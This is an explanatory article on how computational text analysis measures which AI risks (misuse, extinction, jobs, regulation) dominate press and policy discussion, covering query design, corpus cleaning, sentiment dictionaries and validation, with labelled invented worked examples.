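# Computational Text Analysis of How AI Risk Is Discussed: Methods, Findings and Errors since 2014

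## What it means to say that one AI risk dominates the discussion

Computational text analysis uses software to measure what large collections of text contain. Political scientists and communication researchers adopted it because newspapers, speeches and party programmes are produced faster than anyone can read them. Since about 2014, researchers have also used it to study the public debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in press articles, hearings, policy documents and social media posts. Much of this work bears on whether software can show which worry about AI dominates public discussion, and when that changed.

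Impressions are a poor guide to which AI risk dominates the discussion. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers, started from the observation that much media attention since March 2023 had gone to long-term risk and fears of human extinction. Of the 74 articles about AI in its corpus (the collection of texts that a study analyses), 11 argued about long-term risk, 31 argued about short-term risk, and 32 had no core argument about risk. The impression and the count could both be right, because the study covered only Swedish opinion pages. But "extinction dominates" has at least five meanings, and a study that measures one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

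### Four concerns, one of them a remedy

The concerns people most often set against each other are misuse, extinction, jobs and regulation. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks or propaganda. Extinction is shorthand for existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Jobs covers the fear that AI will displace workers or lower their pay. Regulation is the question of what binding rules, if any, governments should set for AI.

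Regulation is a response to risk, so ranking it against extinction compares two different kinds of thing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes framing the news as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, so as to define a problem, diagnose its cause, judge it morally or recommend a remedy. In these terms, misuse, extinction and job loss are problems, while regulation is a remedy. An op-ed that demands licences for AI laboratories because AI might kill everyone contains both a problem and a remedy, and the two do not compete for the reader's attention as two fears would.

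Catalogues of AI risk cover only harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the reports of AI committees in US states with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that researchers at MIT maintain. It lists the repository's seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Misuse has its own domain, job loss falls under socioeconomic harm, and extinction fits most naturally under system safety, but no domain covers regulation.

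Studies that build their categories from the texts often mix the two. The Swedish coders gave each article a single label of one or two words. When the labels were grouped, "Ethics" came first with 16 articles, followed by "Regulation" with 10, "Risk" with 9 and, further down, "Labour market" with 5. The same coders separately recorded whether risk was part of each article's core argument, and it was in 42 of the 74. Risk is therefore the subject of 12% of the articles if each gets only one label, but 57% if risk is recorded separately. The "Regulation" group also combines nearly opposite positions, since it includes calls for rules, criticism of the European Union's AI Act and warnings about the lack of rules.

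A larger example comes from *Method, Mind, and Morality*, in which Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) extracted themes from newspaper articles and Twitter posts and grouped them by hand. Their group "issues of AI and society" includes existential risk, job replacement, ethical guidelines and European law. They reasonably present this as a loose grouping, and it would be a mistake to read it as a ranking.

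Talk of regulation is still worth counting, because some people do fear bad regulation, and a debate that moves from dangers to remedies has changed. But it should be measured separately. A cleaner design would rank the harms against each other and then count how often each one appears with a call for regulation.

Some mentions of AI risk fit none of the four. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT came out, news coverage more often mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without specifying the danger. An increase in such mentions can make coverage look more fearful without moving any particular concern up the ranking.

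### Five senses of "dominate"

The simplest sense of dominance is volume, the number of texts that mention a concern. Another is share, the fraction of all the texts studied that mention it. Volume and share often follow different trends because the number of articles about AI has changed enormously.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a group of newspapers publishes 100,000 articles a year on all subjects.

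| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| AI articles that mention extinction | 100 (10%) | 300 (6%) |
| AI articles that mention job loss | 80 (8%) | 900 (18%) |
| AI articles with extinction in the headline | 20 (2%) | 150 (3%) |

Mentions of extinction triple, while their share of AI articles falls from 10% to 6%. The arithmetic is simple: mentions grew threefold, the total grew fivefold, and three fifths of 10% is 6%. A writer who wants to show that doom talk is exploding can cite the first figure, and a writer who wants to show that it is fading can cite the second. Both would be telling the truth. The choice of total matters as well. Measured against all 100,000 articles, the share that mentions extinction rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, so an ordinary reader meets the idea three times as often even as it loses ground within AI coverage. (The percentages need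 not add up to 100, since one article can mention several concerns.)

The last row of the table shows prominence, the third sense, which is how much room or weight a text gives to a concern. In year 1 a fifth of the articles that mention extinction put it in the headline, and in year 2 half of them do, so prominence rises even though share falls. Researchers rarely measure prominence. *Issue salience (Public Diplomacy)*, a reference entry for content analysts, defines salience as the visibility or prominence of a topic but notes that most studies measure it by the number of mentions.

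The AI risk mentioned most often may not be the one people notice most. Barabas and Jerit (2009), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Media Coverage on Policy-Specific Knowledge*, compared surveys of what Americans knew about current policy with the previous six weeks of news from the Associated Press, *USA Today* and *CBS Evening News*. They measured volume (the number of stories containing the correct answer), breadth (whether both newspapers and television covered the topic) and prominence (the number of stories on the front page or before the first commercial break). All three were associated with greater knowledge, but volume was not the most important. The study tested knowledge of facts about topics such as gun control and Social Security, in an older media environment, so it does not settle how people come to worry about AI.

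A concern can also dominate by its position in a semantic network, a graph whose nodes are terms and whose links join terms that occur together. A well-connected term has high centrality. Regulation can be central regardless of how worried people are, because it is a possible remedy for every harm and can therefore occur alongside all of them. A term can thus have high centrality even if only a modest share of the texts use it.

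The fifth sense is intensity of tone. Fifty articles written in the language of catastrophe may affect readers more than 500 that discuss retraining schemes. Researchers usually approximate tone with a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative the wording is. Entman warned against this kind of tallying well before anyone applied it to AI. He wrote that coders often "simply tote up" the positive and negative messages and infer the dominant meaning from the total, as if every message were equally noticeable. He defined the dominant meaning as the interpretation that most people are most likely to notice, process and accept. Because that depends on the audience, counting texts alone cannot show which meaning is dominant.

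Even when "dominates" is used in only one sense, a single ranking can hide different rankings in different groups of sources. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that malicious actors and misuse were the most salient risks in right-leaning outlets, while socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most salient in left-leaning ones. If the two groups are pooled, the top-ranked risk depends partly on how many outlets of each kind the corpus contains.

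### How text becomes data

Every method begins by collecting texts, usually by searching a news archive for terms such as "artificial intelligence". Anthis and colleagues gathered 530,445 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. They removed texts in other languages, fragments and badly scanned pages, about 30% of the total, which left 371,312. Since many newspaper articles mention AI only in passing, they analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term, on average 84 words out of 789. This excludes, for example, a paragraph on mass unemployment further down the page. When they analysed whole articles, they got similar results but fewer themes specific to AI.

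Anthis and colleagues then cleaned the text by removing web addresses, numbers, punctuation, emojis and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning by themselves. They put everything in lower case, joined frequent word pairs such as "big data" into big_data, and reduced verbs to their base form, so that "kicked" became "kick". The remaining units, called tokens, are usually single words but sometimes joined phrases.

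The software then counts the words in each document. *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (Wesslen, 2018) describes the usual format for these counts, a table called the document-term matrix. It has one row for each document and one column for each word, and each cell gives the number of times that word occurs in that document. Researchers call this a "bag of words" because the table doesn't record the order of the words.

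The loss can be serious because many standard lists of stop words include "will" and "not". Removing those words reduces both "AI will destroy jobs" and "AI will not destroy jobs" to the tokens ai, destroy and jobs, so the prediction and its denial look identical in the table. Many of these errors may cancel out over thousands of articles, and they may hardly matter for finding out what a text is about, but they matter a great deal for finding out what it claims. Wesslen also warns of "forking paths", meaning that small decisions about cleaning, which many researchers leave at the software's default settings, can change the results.

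A word in the table is only a sign of a concern, and sometimes a misleading one. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) describes an article that contained both "artificial intelligence" and the risk word "threat". The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only because MIT had mentioned its "beneficial use". The same problem occurred on a larger scale in the Swedish study, where a search returned 318 articles that mentioned AI and the researchers, after reading them, judged that 74 were about it.

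Dictionary methods count the words on a fixed list, such as "threat" and "danger", and most simple sentiment scores do the same with lists of positive and negative words. Topic models group words or documents into themes that no one has named beforehand. Semantic networks map which terms occur together. Classifiers assign each text to categories that the researcher has fixed in advance. Some learn from labelled examples, and others are language models that follow written instructions and work from the text itself rather than from a table of word counts. In hand coding, people read the texts and assign the categories, either as the main method or to check the software.

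### The events that serve as markers

To say when the discussion changed, a study needs dates at which to compare before with after. These come up most often, or are likely to in studies of recent years:

- **July 2014:** the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which argues that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves.
- **October 2014:** Elon Musk tells an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon".
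- **January 2015:** the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, publishes an open letter on keeping AI "robust and beneficial".
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **22 March 2023:** a second letter from the institute asks laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months.
- **16 May 2023:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee and proposes licences for powerful models.
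- **30 May 2023:** the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that puts extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **1–2 November 2023:** the British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain decline to sign its declaration.
- **October 2025:** the Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.
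- **February 2026:** India hosts the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit.

Galanos argues in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had little or no experience of programming AI, popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018. This is a sociologist's interpretation, and counts of texts could in principle test part of it.

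The markers for 2023 are close together. The pause letter and the extinction statement are ten weeks apart, and the Senate hearing falls between them. A study that counts articles by month groups the hearing with the statement, so it cannot show which of them changed the amount of coverage. The Swedish corpus ends in October 2023 and the newspaper corpus of Anthis and colleagues ends in June 2024, so neither covers the more recent markers from 2025 and 2026.

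### Checking the measurement

Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argued in *Text as Data* that researchers must validate an automated method for each use, a rule that most of this field at least claims to follow. They reasoned that automated methods rest on models of language that are wrong but can still be useful, and that no method is best for every task. A method that works well on one set of texts may fail on another, so a dictionary that performs well on company reports still needs to be validated on newspaper articles about AI before researchers rely on it there.

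To validate the count in the invented example, a researcher might read a random 100 of the 300 articles from year 2 in which the software found "extinction". Suppose 60 concern the end of humanity and the rest concern endangered species or the "extinction" of high-street banks. The estimate then drops from 300 articles to about 180, and the share from 6% to 3.6%. The researcher should also read a sample of the articles without the word, because the search misses those that express the same fear in other words, such as "wipe out humanity".

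It is debatable what such a check establishes. A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same answer. *How we do things with words* (2019) points out that when nobody can objectively determine what a text expresses, a high accuracy score is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models and three human coders (the authors) labelled the texts separately under identical written instructions, and 165 crowd workers also took part. The authors measured agreement among the human coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance.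 If coders disagree on 10% of comparisons where chance would give 40%, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75.

Recent models agreed with the human coders about as often as the human coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed on the same texts that people disagreed on, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between software and a human label is not automatically the software's error, because the text or the instructions may be ambiguous. This seems right for AI risk. Careful readers will disagree about whether an article that asks for "guardrails against dangerous AI" is about regulation, misuse or extinction, and one person's label does not settle the question. However, people and models that follow the same instructions can agree perfectly and still all be wrong, for example if the instructions mistakenly list regulation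 as a risk.

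## How the choice of texts and search words shapes the answer

A researcher first chooses the outlets and writes a query, the combination of words an article must contain for an archive to return it. These choices can determine which AI risk ranks first in the results. Reading a sample of the corpus can reveal labels that the software got wrong, but not articles that never entered the corpus.

### What a query lets in

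Crépel (2023), in *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*, gives two queries that researchers at Sciences Po's médialab in Paris ran on press archives, one for British and American outlets and one for French ones. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis for a single idea. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, which compares coverage before and after the chatbot's release, used Google searches of popular news sites.

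| Search | Words | Texts searched | Articles returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crépel, English | AI, algorithm, machine learning, deep learning, neural network | 47 British and American sources, 2015–2019 | 29,342 |
| Crépel, French | "intelligence artificielle", IA, algorithme, and French and English terms for machine learning, deep learning and neural networks | Titles and opening paragraphs in 281 French sources, 2011–2020 | 45,608 |
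| Nerlich | "existential risk" together with AI or "artificial intelligence" | English-language news, 2005 to June 2023 | Over 2,000 |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | AI, ChatGPT and machine learning, in separate searches | 18 news sites, May 2022 to May 2023 | 15,539 before cleaning |

Adding "algorithm" to the search words brings in articles about different worries. In the English-language articles that criticised the technology, Crépel found that privacy, bias, surveillance and discrimination clustered around "algorithm", while job losses, an arms race and human extinction clustered around "robots" and "AI". The "algorithm" group made up 52% of those articles. Some of that group presumably also contain "AI", so a search without "algorithm" would still find those. The articles it missed would mostly be about bias and surveillance, and few would be about extinction.

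An invented example shows how the choice of search words can reverse a ranking. Suppose 1,000 articles contain "AI", of which 200 mention job loss and 100 mention bias. Another 600 contain "algorithm" but not "AI", of which 30 mention job loss and 240 mention bias. A search for "AI" alone puts job loss ahead, by 20% to 10%. Adding "algorithm" puts bias ahead, with 340 of 1,600 articles (21%) against 230 (14%). Both results are valid, because they rest on different definitions of a story about AI. When researchers choose the search words, they decide whether a story about a biased credit-scoring algorithm counts, even if they never discuss the question.

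Nerlich's query suits its purpose of surveying how the press had discussed existential risk from AI. But because every article it returns contains the phrase "existential risk", the results cannot show whether the press discussed that risk more or less often than any other worry. The query would also miss a report that used only the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement, "the risk of extinction from AI".

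Even the punctuation of a query can change which articles it returns. Nerlich gives hers as 'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence', without brackets. A search system that handles AND before OR would return every article containing "artificial intelligence", whether or not it mentioned existential risk. The total of about 2,000 articles in 18 years suggests that Nexis processed the query as Nerlich intended, but another researcher using it in a different archive could get a very different corpus.

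Searching for an abbreviation can bring in unrelated articles. "AI" can also mean avian influenza, and a search that ignores capitalization will find the artist Ai Weiwei. In French farming news, "IA" often stands for *insémination artificielle*. Some researchers therefore search only for the full name, which gives a cleaner corpus but misses every article that uses only the abbreviation. Such articles have probably become more common as the technology has become familiar, so the share missed has probably grown. Suppose 90% of AI articles spelled out the name in an early year and 60% did in a later one. A tenfold rise from 1,000 articles to 10,000 would then look like a rise from 900 to 6,000, which is less than sevenfold.

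Searches can also miss texts that use only a product's name. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found 209 articles that mentioned ChatGPT without mentioning AI. They made up only 3% of the cleaned collection, but all such articles must date from after ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison that searched only for "AI" would undercount the later coverage.

### How differently people choose search words

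King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), tested how consistently people pick search words for the same subject. They asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective college, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare", from around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, the health insurance law. The participants, who could look at a sample of the posts, had to list words that would pick out those about Obamacare and leave out the rest.

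The median participant listed 8 words. Together the group produced 149 different words, 66% of which were each listed by only one person. When King and colleagues repeated the exercise with posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59%. No two people wrote the same list. Nearly all the words were recognisably relevant once someone had thought of them, so the difficulty was in recalling them. King and colleagues cite psychological research showing that having a few words in mind tends to make it harder to recall others.

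Some of the suggested words, such as "needles" for Obamacare, were marginal, so King and colleagues used the Boston data to test whether the differences between lists mattered. They retrieved posts with each of the 43 lists, scored every word in those posts as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1), added up the scores for each post, and averaged the totals for each list. Depending on the list, people appeared to have been extremely negative, slightly negative or fairly positive in the month after the bombings. Lists that retrieved expressions of community spirit scored higher than lists that retrieved posts about the attack itself.

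The participants were mostly students and the subject was not AI, so the percentages may not apply to specialists who study AI coverage. But people seem more likely to disagree about search words for AI risk than for a bombing in a named city on a known day. A researcher who searches for "alignment" and "loss of control" will retrieve texts from a different debate than one who searches for "deepfake" and "fraud".

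King and colleagues' remedy has the computer suggest words and a person choose among them, because people recognise relevant words much better than they recall them. Applied to extinction risk, it might work as follows:

1. The researcher gathers a reference set of articles that are certainly about the subject, such as those containing "existential risk from AI", and a larger search set of other articles about AI.
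2. Several classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart from their wording.
3. The classifiers then label the search set. The articles they mistake for members of the reference set are useful, since they resemble it without containing the original phrase.
4. The software compares how often each word occurs in these lookalikes and in the rest of the search set. A word found in 5 of 10 lookalikes and 15 of 50 other articles goes on the list of promising words, because 50% is more than 30%, even though the word occurs in more of the other articles.
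5. The software ranks the words by how well they separate the two groups. The researcher picks the good ones, adds them to the query and repeats the process.

In a test on posts about the Boston bombing, King and colleagues removed the two most obvious search terms and ran the procedure once without human help. It suggested words such as "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim". It also listed "tsarnaev", the surname of the two bombers, among the words marking irrelevant posts, an error that an informed person would notice immediately. The method still depends on judgement, since two researchers shown the same list may choose different words, and it can find only words that appear in the search set. If every article in that set had to mention "AI", the procedure will never suggest words from stories that mention algorithms but not AI.

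### Which outlets, and in which language

Many findings about "the media" come from a small group of newspapers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* notes that the *New York Times* was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies, and that the vast majority of studies covered only American or British outlets. One reporter's interests and favourite phrases can also look like a feature of press coverage in general. In one earlier sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, a single journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200.

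*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* started from a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites to get closer to what the general public reads. It excluded sites that required a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, partly because collecting text from behind a paywall is technically and legally difficult. The 18 remaining sites included the *Daily Mail*, *People* and five Indian outlets.

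This is a reasonable choice for studying what ordinary readers come across but a poor one for studying what officials and executives read. The authors acknowledge that paywalled or specialist publications may shape high-level debate as much or more. The choice also complicates comparison with older work. If coverage on these sites is more fearful than *New York Times* coverage was in 2018, the difference could come from ChatGPT, the passage of time or the change in the kind of outlet studied. The study's own before-and-after comparison avoids this problem by using the same sites throughout.

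The focus on English also limits the conclusions because a query does not translate word for word. Crépel's French query contains both *apprentissage profond* and "deep learning". A literal translation of an English query would include only the French term and miss articles that use only the English one. Researchers comparing countries therefore need someone who knows how each country's press writes about AI.

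### From 15,539 articles to 5,846

Cleaning can remove more texts than it keeps. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* used 54 Google searches, three keywords for each of 18 sites, to collect 15,539 articles. The final corpus included 38% of them.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Articles retrieved | | 15,539 |
| Not in English | 132 | 15,407 |
| Complete or near-complete duplicates | 4,827 | 10,580 |
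| No mention of AI in the article itself | 4,525 | 6,055 |
| Mention ChatGPT but not AI | 209 | 5,846 |

The 4,525 articles without AI in the body matched because the term occurred elsewhere on the page, for example in its code. Such matches can distort a trend as well as a total. If a news site adds an "AI" link to its menu, every page with that menu may match, including old articles on unrelated subjects. In a monthly chart of the raw hits, many of the matches would have come from the design of the pages rather than the text of the articles.

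Duplicates are harder to handle because they arise in different ways. When searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" both return the same page, the second copy is an artefact and should be removed. But when a site republishes a story under a new headline, or an aggregator such as MSN carries another outlet's article, the copy is real and may reach new readers. Suppose 30 sites carry the same agency report on the extinction statement. Counting it once measures how much journalists wrote, while counting it 30 times comes closer to measuring how often readers could encounter it. Either rule is defensible, but the choice may affect the ranking of concerns, because agency stories about dramatic statements are probably republished more widely than local reports about job losses.

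Search engines also introduce bias. The researchers mention indications that Google gives more weight to recent pages, though they could not establish whether this affected their sample and judged the dataset sound overall. The risk is greatest for their finding that attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's release. If the sites had published 1,000 relevant articles before the release and 5,000 after it, and Google had returned 20% of the older articles and 40% of the newer ones, the researchers would have collected 200 and 2,000, making a fivefold rise look tenfold. The real distortion may be far smaller. The share of articles that mention danger within each period is more reliable, provided that Google did not favour alarming stories, because missing articles reduce both the number that mention danger and the total.

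### When words change their meaning

The same query can measure different things in different years. In Crépel's corpus from 2015 to 2019, critical articles mentioned technologies such as self-driving cars, killer robots, Siri, facial recognition and IBM's Watson. By 2024, "AI" in a news article often meant a chatbot or an image generator. If misinformation takes up a larger share of AI coverage, people may have become more worried about it, or "AI" may just refer more often to programs that generate text.

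Conversely, people sometimes keep discussing the same thing under a new name. King and colleagues call this conversational drift and give the example of "gay marriage", which supporters came to call "marriage equality". A search for the old name would gradually lose the supporters and keep the opponents, so opinion would seem to turn against same-sex marriage. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a count of "AI safety" in official documents would fall for that reason alone.

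The most abrupt change came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change statutes or documents already issued. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including software that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes.

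Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so the word was a useful sign that a text was about extinction or loss of control. It is no longer a useful sign in federal documents. Suppose an agency publishes 1,000 documents a quarter, of which 200 mention AI and 5 of those discuss superintelligence in the older sense. If the agency then replaces "AI" with "superintelligence" in 140 of the other 195, the number mentioning superintelligence rises 29-fold, from 5 to 145, and the number using "AI" falls sharply, even though nobody at the agency has become more worried.

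The change is also uneven, so a researcher cannot treat 29 September as the date when all official wording switched. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order sets no date for switching and that the White House website still had the phrase "Lead the World in AI" three days later. In October, a cable extended the wording to the State Department's emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Giella found a State Department page that announced a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

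Spelling only partly helps to tell the meanings apart. The order uses two capitalised words, whereas the technology industry usually writes one. But routine text cleaning puts everything in lower case, and journalists do not keep to the distinction, as Giella's headline shows. The abbreviation is even more ambiguous, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has begun adopting the new term according to the Wiley alert, has long used "SI" in its publications for the International System of Units.

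Members of Congress need not follow the order. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would keep "artificial intelligence" and reserve the new term for models at or near superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence in the older sense. The difference in usage affects counts of terms in official records. AI Index (2021), a Stanford report, found that mentions of AI in the Congressional Record had more than tripled from one Congress to the next. A similar count of agency documents from late 2026 could falsely suggest that interest in AI had collapsed. Researchers measuring the volume of discussion can avoid this by counting the old and new terms together. Those measuring fear of extinction in federal documents would do better to leave out "Super Intelligence" and search for phrases such as "loss of human control".

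### What a study should disclose, and which checks help

Readers can judge a corpus only if they can reconstruct it. A study should print the exact query, including brackets, and name the archive, the date of the search and the part of the article searched. It should also list the number of articles from each outlet, and report how many texts each cleaning step removed and by what rule. Studies less often list the search terms the researchers considered and rejected, with their reasons, but this is just as useful.

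Running several queries is the easiest check. In the invented example above, a researcher who reported results with and without "algorithm" would show readers that whether job loss or bias ranks higher depends on that word. If one concern ranks first under a narrow query, a broad query and one that a colleague wrote independently, readers can be more confident in the finding. Reading some of the articles that only the broad query returns will show whether they are relevant.

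For claims about change over time, a fixed panel of outlets matters more. Archives gain and lose titles as licences begin and end, which can produce a trend even when no newspaper has changed its coverage. Suppose each outlet publishes 100 articles about AI a year. In right-leaning outlets, 30 of these mention misuse and 15 mention job loss, while in left-leaning ones, 15 mention misuse and 25 mention job loss. An archive with six right-leaning and four left-leaning titles contains 240 articles on misuse and 190 on job loss. The next year it adds six left-leaning titles, and the totals become 330 and 340. Job loss has overtaken misuse, although no outlet has changed its coverage. Dividing by the number of AI articles does not remove this false trend, but counting only the original ten titles does.

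Counting all the articles that the panel published, on any subject, guards against a different error, which is overlooking changes in total output. If an outlet cuts its output from 100,000 articles a year to 80,000 but still runs 400 on AI risk, the share on AI risk rises from 0.4% to 0.5% while the raw count stays the same. Archives do not always give the total, but researchers can estimate it by searching the same outlets for a very common word unrelated to AI, such as "said", if the archive reports the full number of matches.

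## Word counts, risk dictionaries and sentiment scores

The easiest way to find out which worries a corpus contains is to count words from a fixed list, or dictionary. A risk dictionary might list "layoffs", "unemployment" and "job losses" under the heading "jobs", and "extinction" and "existential risk" under "extinction". Software then records which headings have matches in each article, or how many. The simplest sentiment scores also come from matching words against a list.

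### Scoring a sentence

A tiny tone dictionary might contain four positive words (benefit, help, improve, safe) and four negative ones (danger, fear, harm, threat). It could be applied to this invented sentence: "Doctors say AI could help patients and improve care, but unions fear job losses."

1. The software finds two positive words, "help" and "improve".
2. It finds one negative word, "fear".
3. It subtracts the negative count from the positive: 2 − 1 = +1.
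4. It divides by the 14 words in the sentence, so that long texts do not get extreme scores just for being long: +1/14, or about +0.07.

Some tools divide by the number of matched words instead, which would give +1/3, or +0.33, so scores from different tools are not directly comparable. The risk dictionary would record one mention of jobs and none of extinction. So far the results are sensible. The same procedure gives the wrong sign for these two sentences:

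| Invented sentence | Positive words | Negative words | Score | A human reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is not a threat, and there is no danger." | 0 | 2 | −2/10 = −0.20 | Reassuring |
| "The minister mocked claims that AI will be safe and benefit everyone." | 2 | 0 | +2/12 = +0.17 | Critical |

Some tools handle negation by reversing the sign of any listed word within, say, three words of "not" or "no". That corrects the first sentence's score to +0.20. But the same rule reverses "threat" in "AI is not only a threat but a danger", so that sentence scores as neutral. The second sentence is harder to score correctly, because the positive words belong to people the minister disagrees with, and no word list contains that information. Risk dictionaries have the same weakness. An article that quotes a warning about extinction in order to ridicule it counts as a mention of extinction.

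Dictionaries can also misclassify single words. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Best Practices for Measuring News Sentiment Using 'Off-the-Shelf' Dictionaries* that a widely used list treats "trump" as a positive word, as in "to trump an argument". Software that ignores capital letters and grammar will therefore score political news from the past decade as more positive than it is. In AI coverage, a report that software finds cancer early and prevents deaths is good news, but many tone lists would count "cancer" and "deaths" as negative.

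Even with a perfect sentiment score, it would be unclear what was being measured. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) argues that "sentiment" mixes emotion with opinion, which may not agree. An op-ed that describes AI catastrophe in horrifying terms and praises a new safety law expresses negative emotion but a favourable opinion of regulation. Optimism differs from both. "Machines will soon drive better than people" is an optimistic forecast that expresses little emotion.

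### How fast coverage grew

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided word lists because, they noted, traditional sentiment analysis does not capture optimism. They collected every article the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in total, and used software to extract the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid crowd workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and optimism on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

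The share of the newspaper's articles that were about AI declined after 1987, when interest in the field slumped, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) covers 3,098 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. Nguyen and Hekman kept an article only if it used an AI term at least twice in the text, or once in the title or summary, which removed many passing mentions. The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

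Interest in the ethics of AI came later than interest in AI. For *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) searched a news database for AI terms close to words such as "ethics" and "moral", and kept 254 articles after removing duplicates and irrelevant items. None were from 2013, 125 were from 2014 to 2017, and 129 were from 2018, up to 11 October, when they ran the search.

Talk of extinction followed a similar timetable. Nerlich searched for "existential risk", in effect a one-entry dictionary, and found that the number of English-language articles rose from about 2017. About 200 of the roughly 2,000 articles were in British newspapers, the first in 2007. These counts don't show whether the term's share of AI coverage rose, because all AI coverage was growing in those years. Reading the British articles revealed more than counting them about who kept the idea in the news.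 After 2012 it was mainly the astronomer Martin Rees and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Nick Bostrom also appeared regularly, and Elon Musk's name became more frequent from 2015. This partly fits Galanos's argument that Musk and Stephen Hawking popularised doomsday scenarios, but in Britain, at least, others had drawn attention to the idea first.

### Was the tone negative?

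The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* finds more support in academic research for the complaint that coverage of AI is too credulous than for the complaint that it is too negative. Many people who build AI have thought the press hostile, and the article reports that computer scientists complain in private of "relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with 'killer robots'".

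Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the belief that negative coverage, and especially imagery from the film *Terminator*, is to blame for public worry about AI. They named this belief the "Terminator Syndrome", less because of the film than because such unchecked beliefs could terminate public engagement with AI before it began. They scored news from 1956 to 2018 with Google Cloud's sentiment tool, a commercial machine-learning model that rates a text from −1 to +1 and does not simply look words up in a list. They concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that coverage was negative. This counts against a general negative bias, but mostly positive coverage can still include some very frightening articles, and readers may remember those best.

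The human ratings in the *New York Times* study suggest the same thing. Fast and Horvitz called an article optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale and pessimistic if it was below. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years. Readers agreed only 70% of the time on which side an article fell, but disagreement alone is unlikely to explain a ratio that large.

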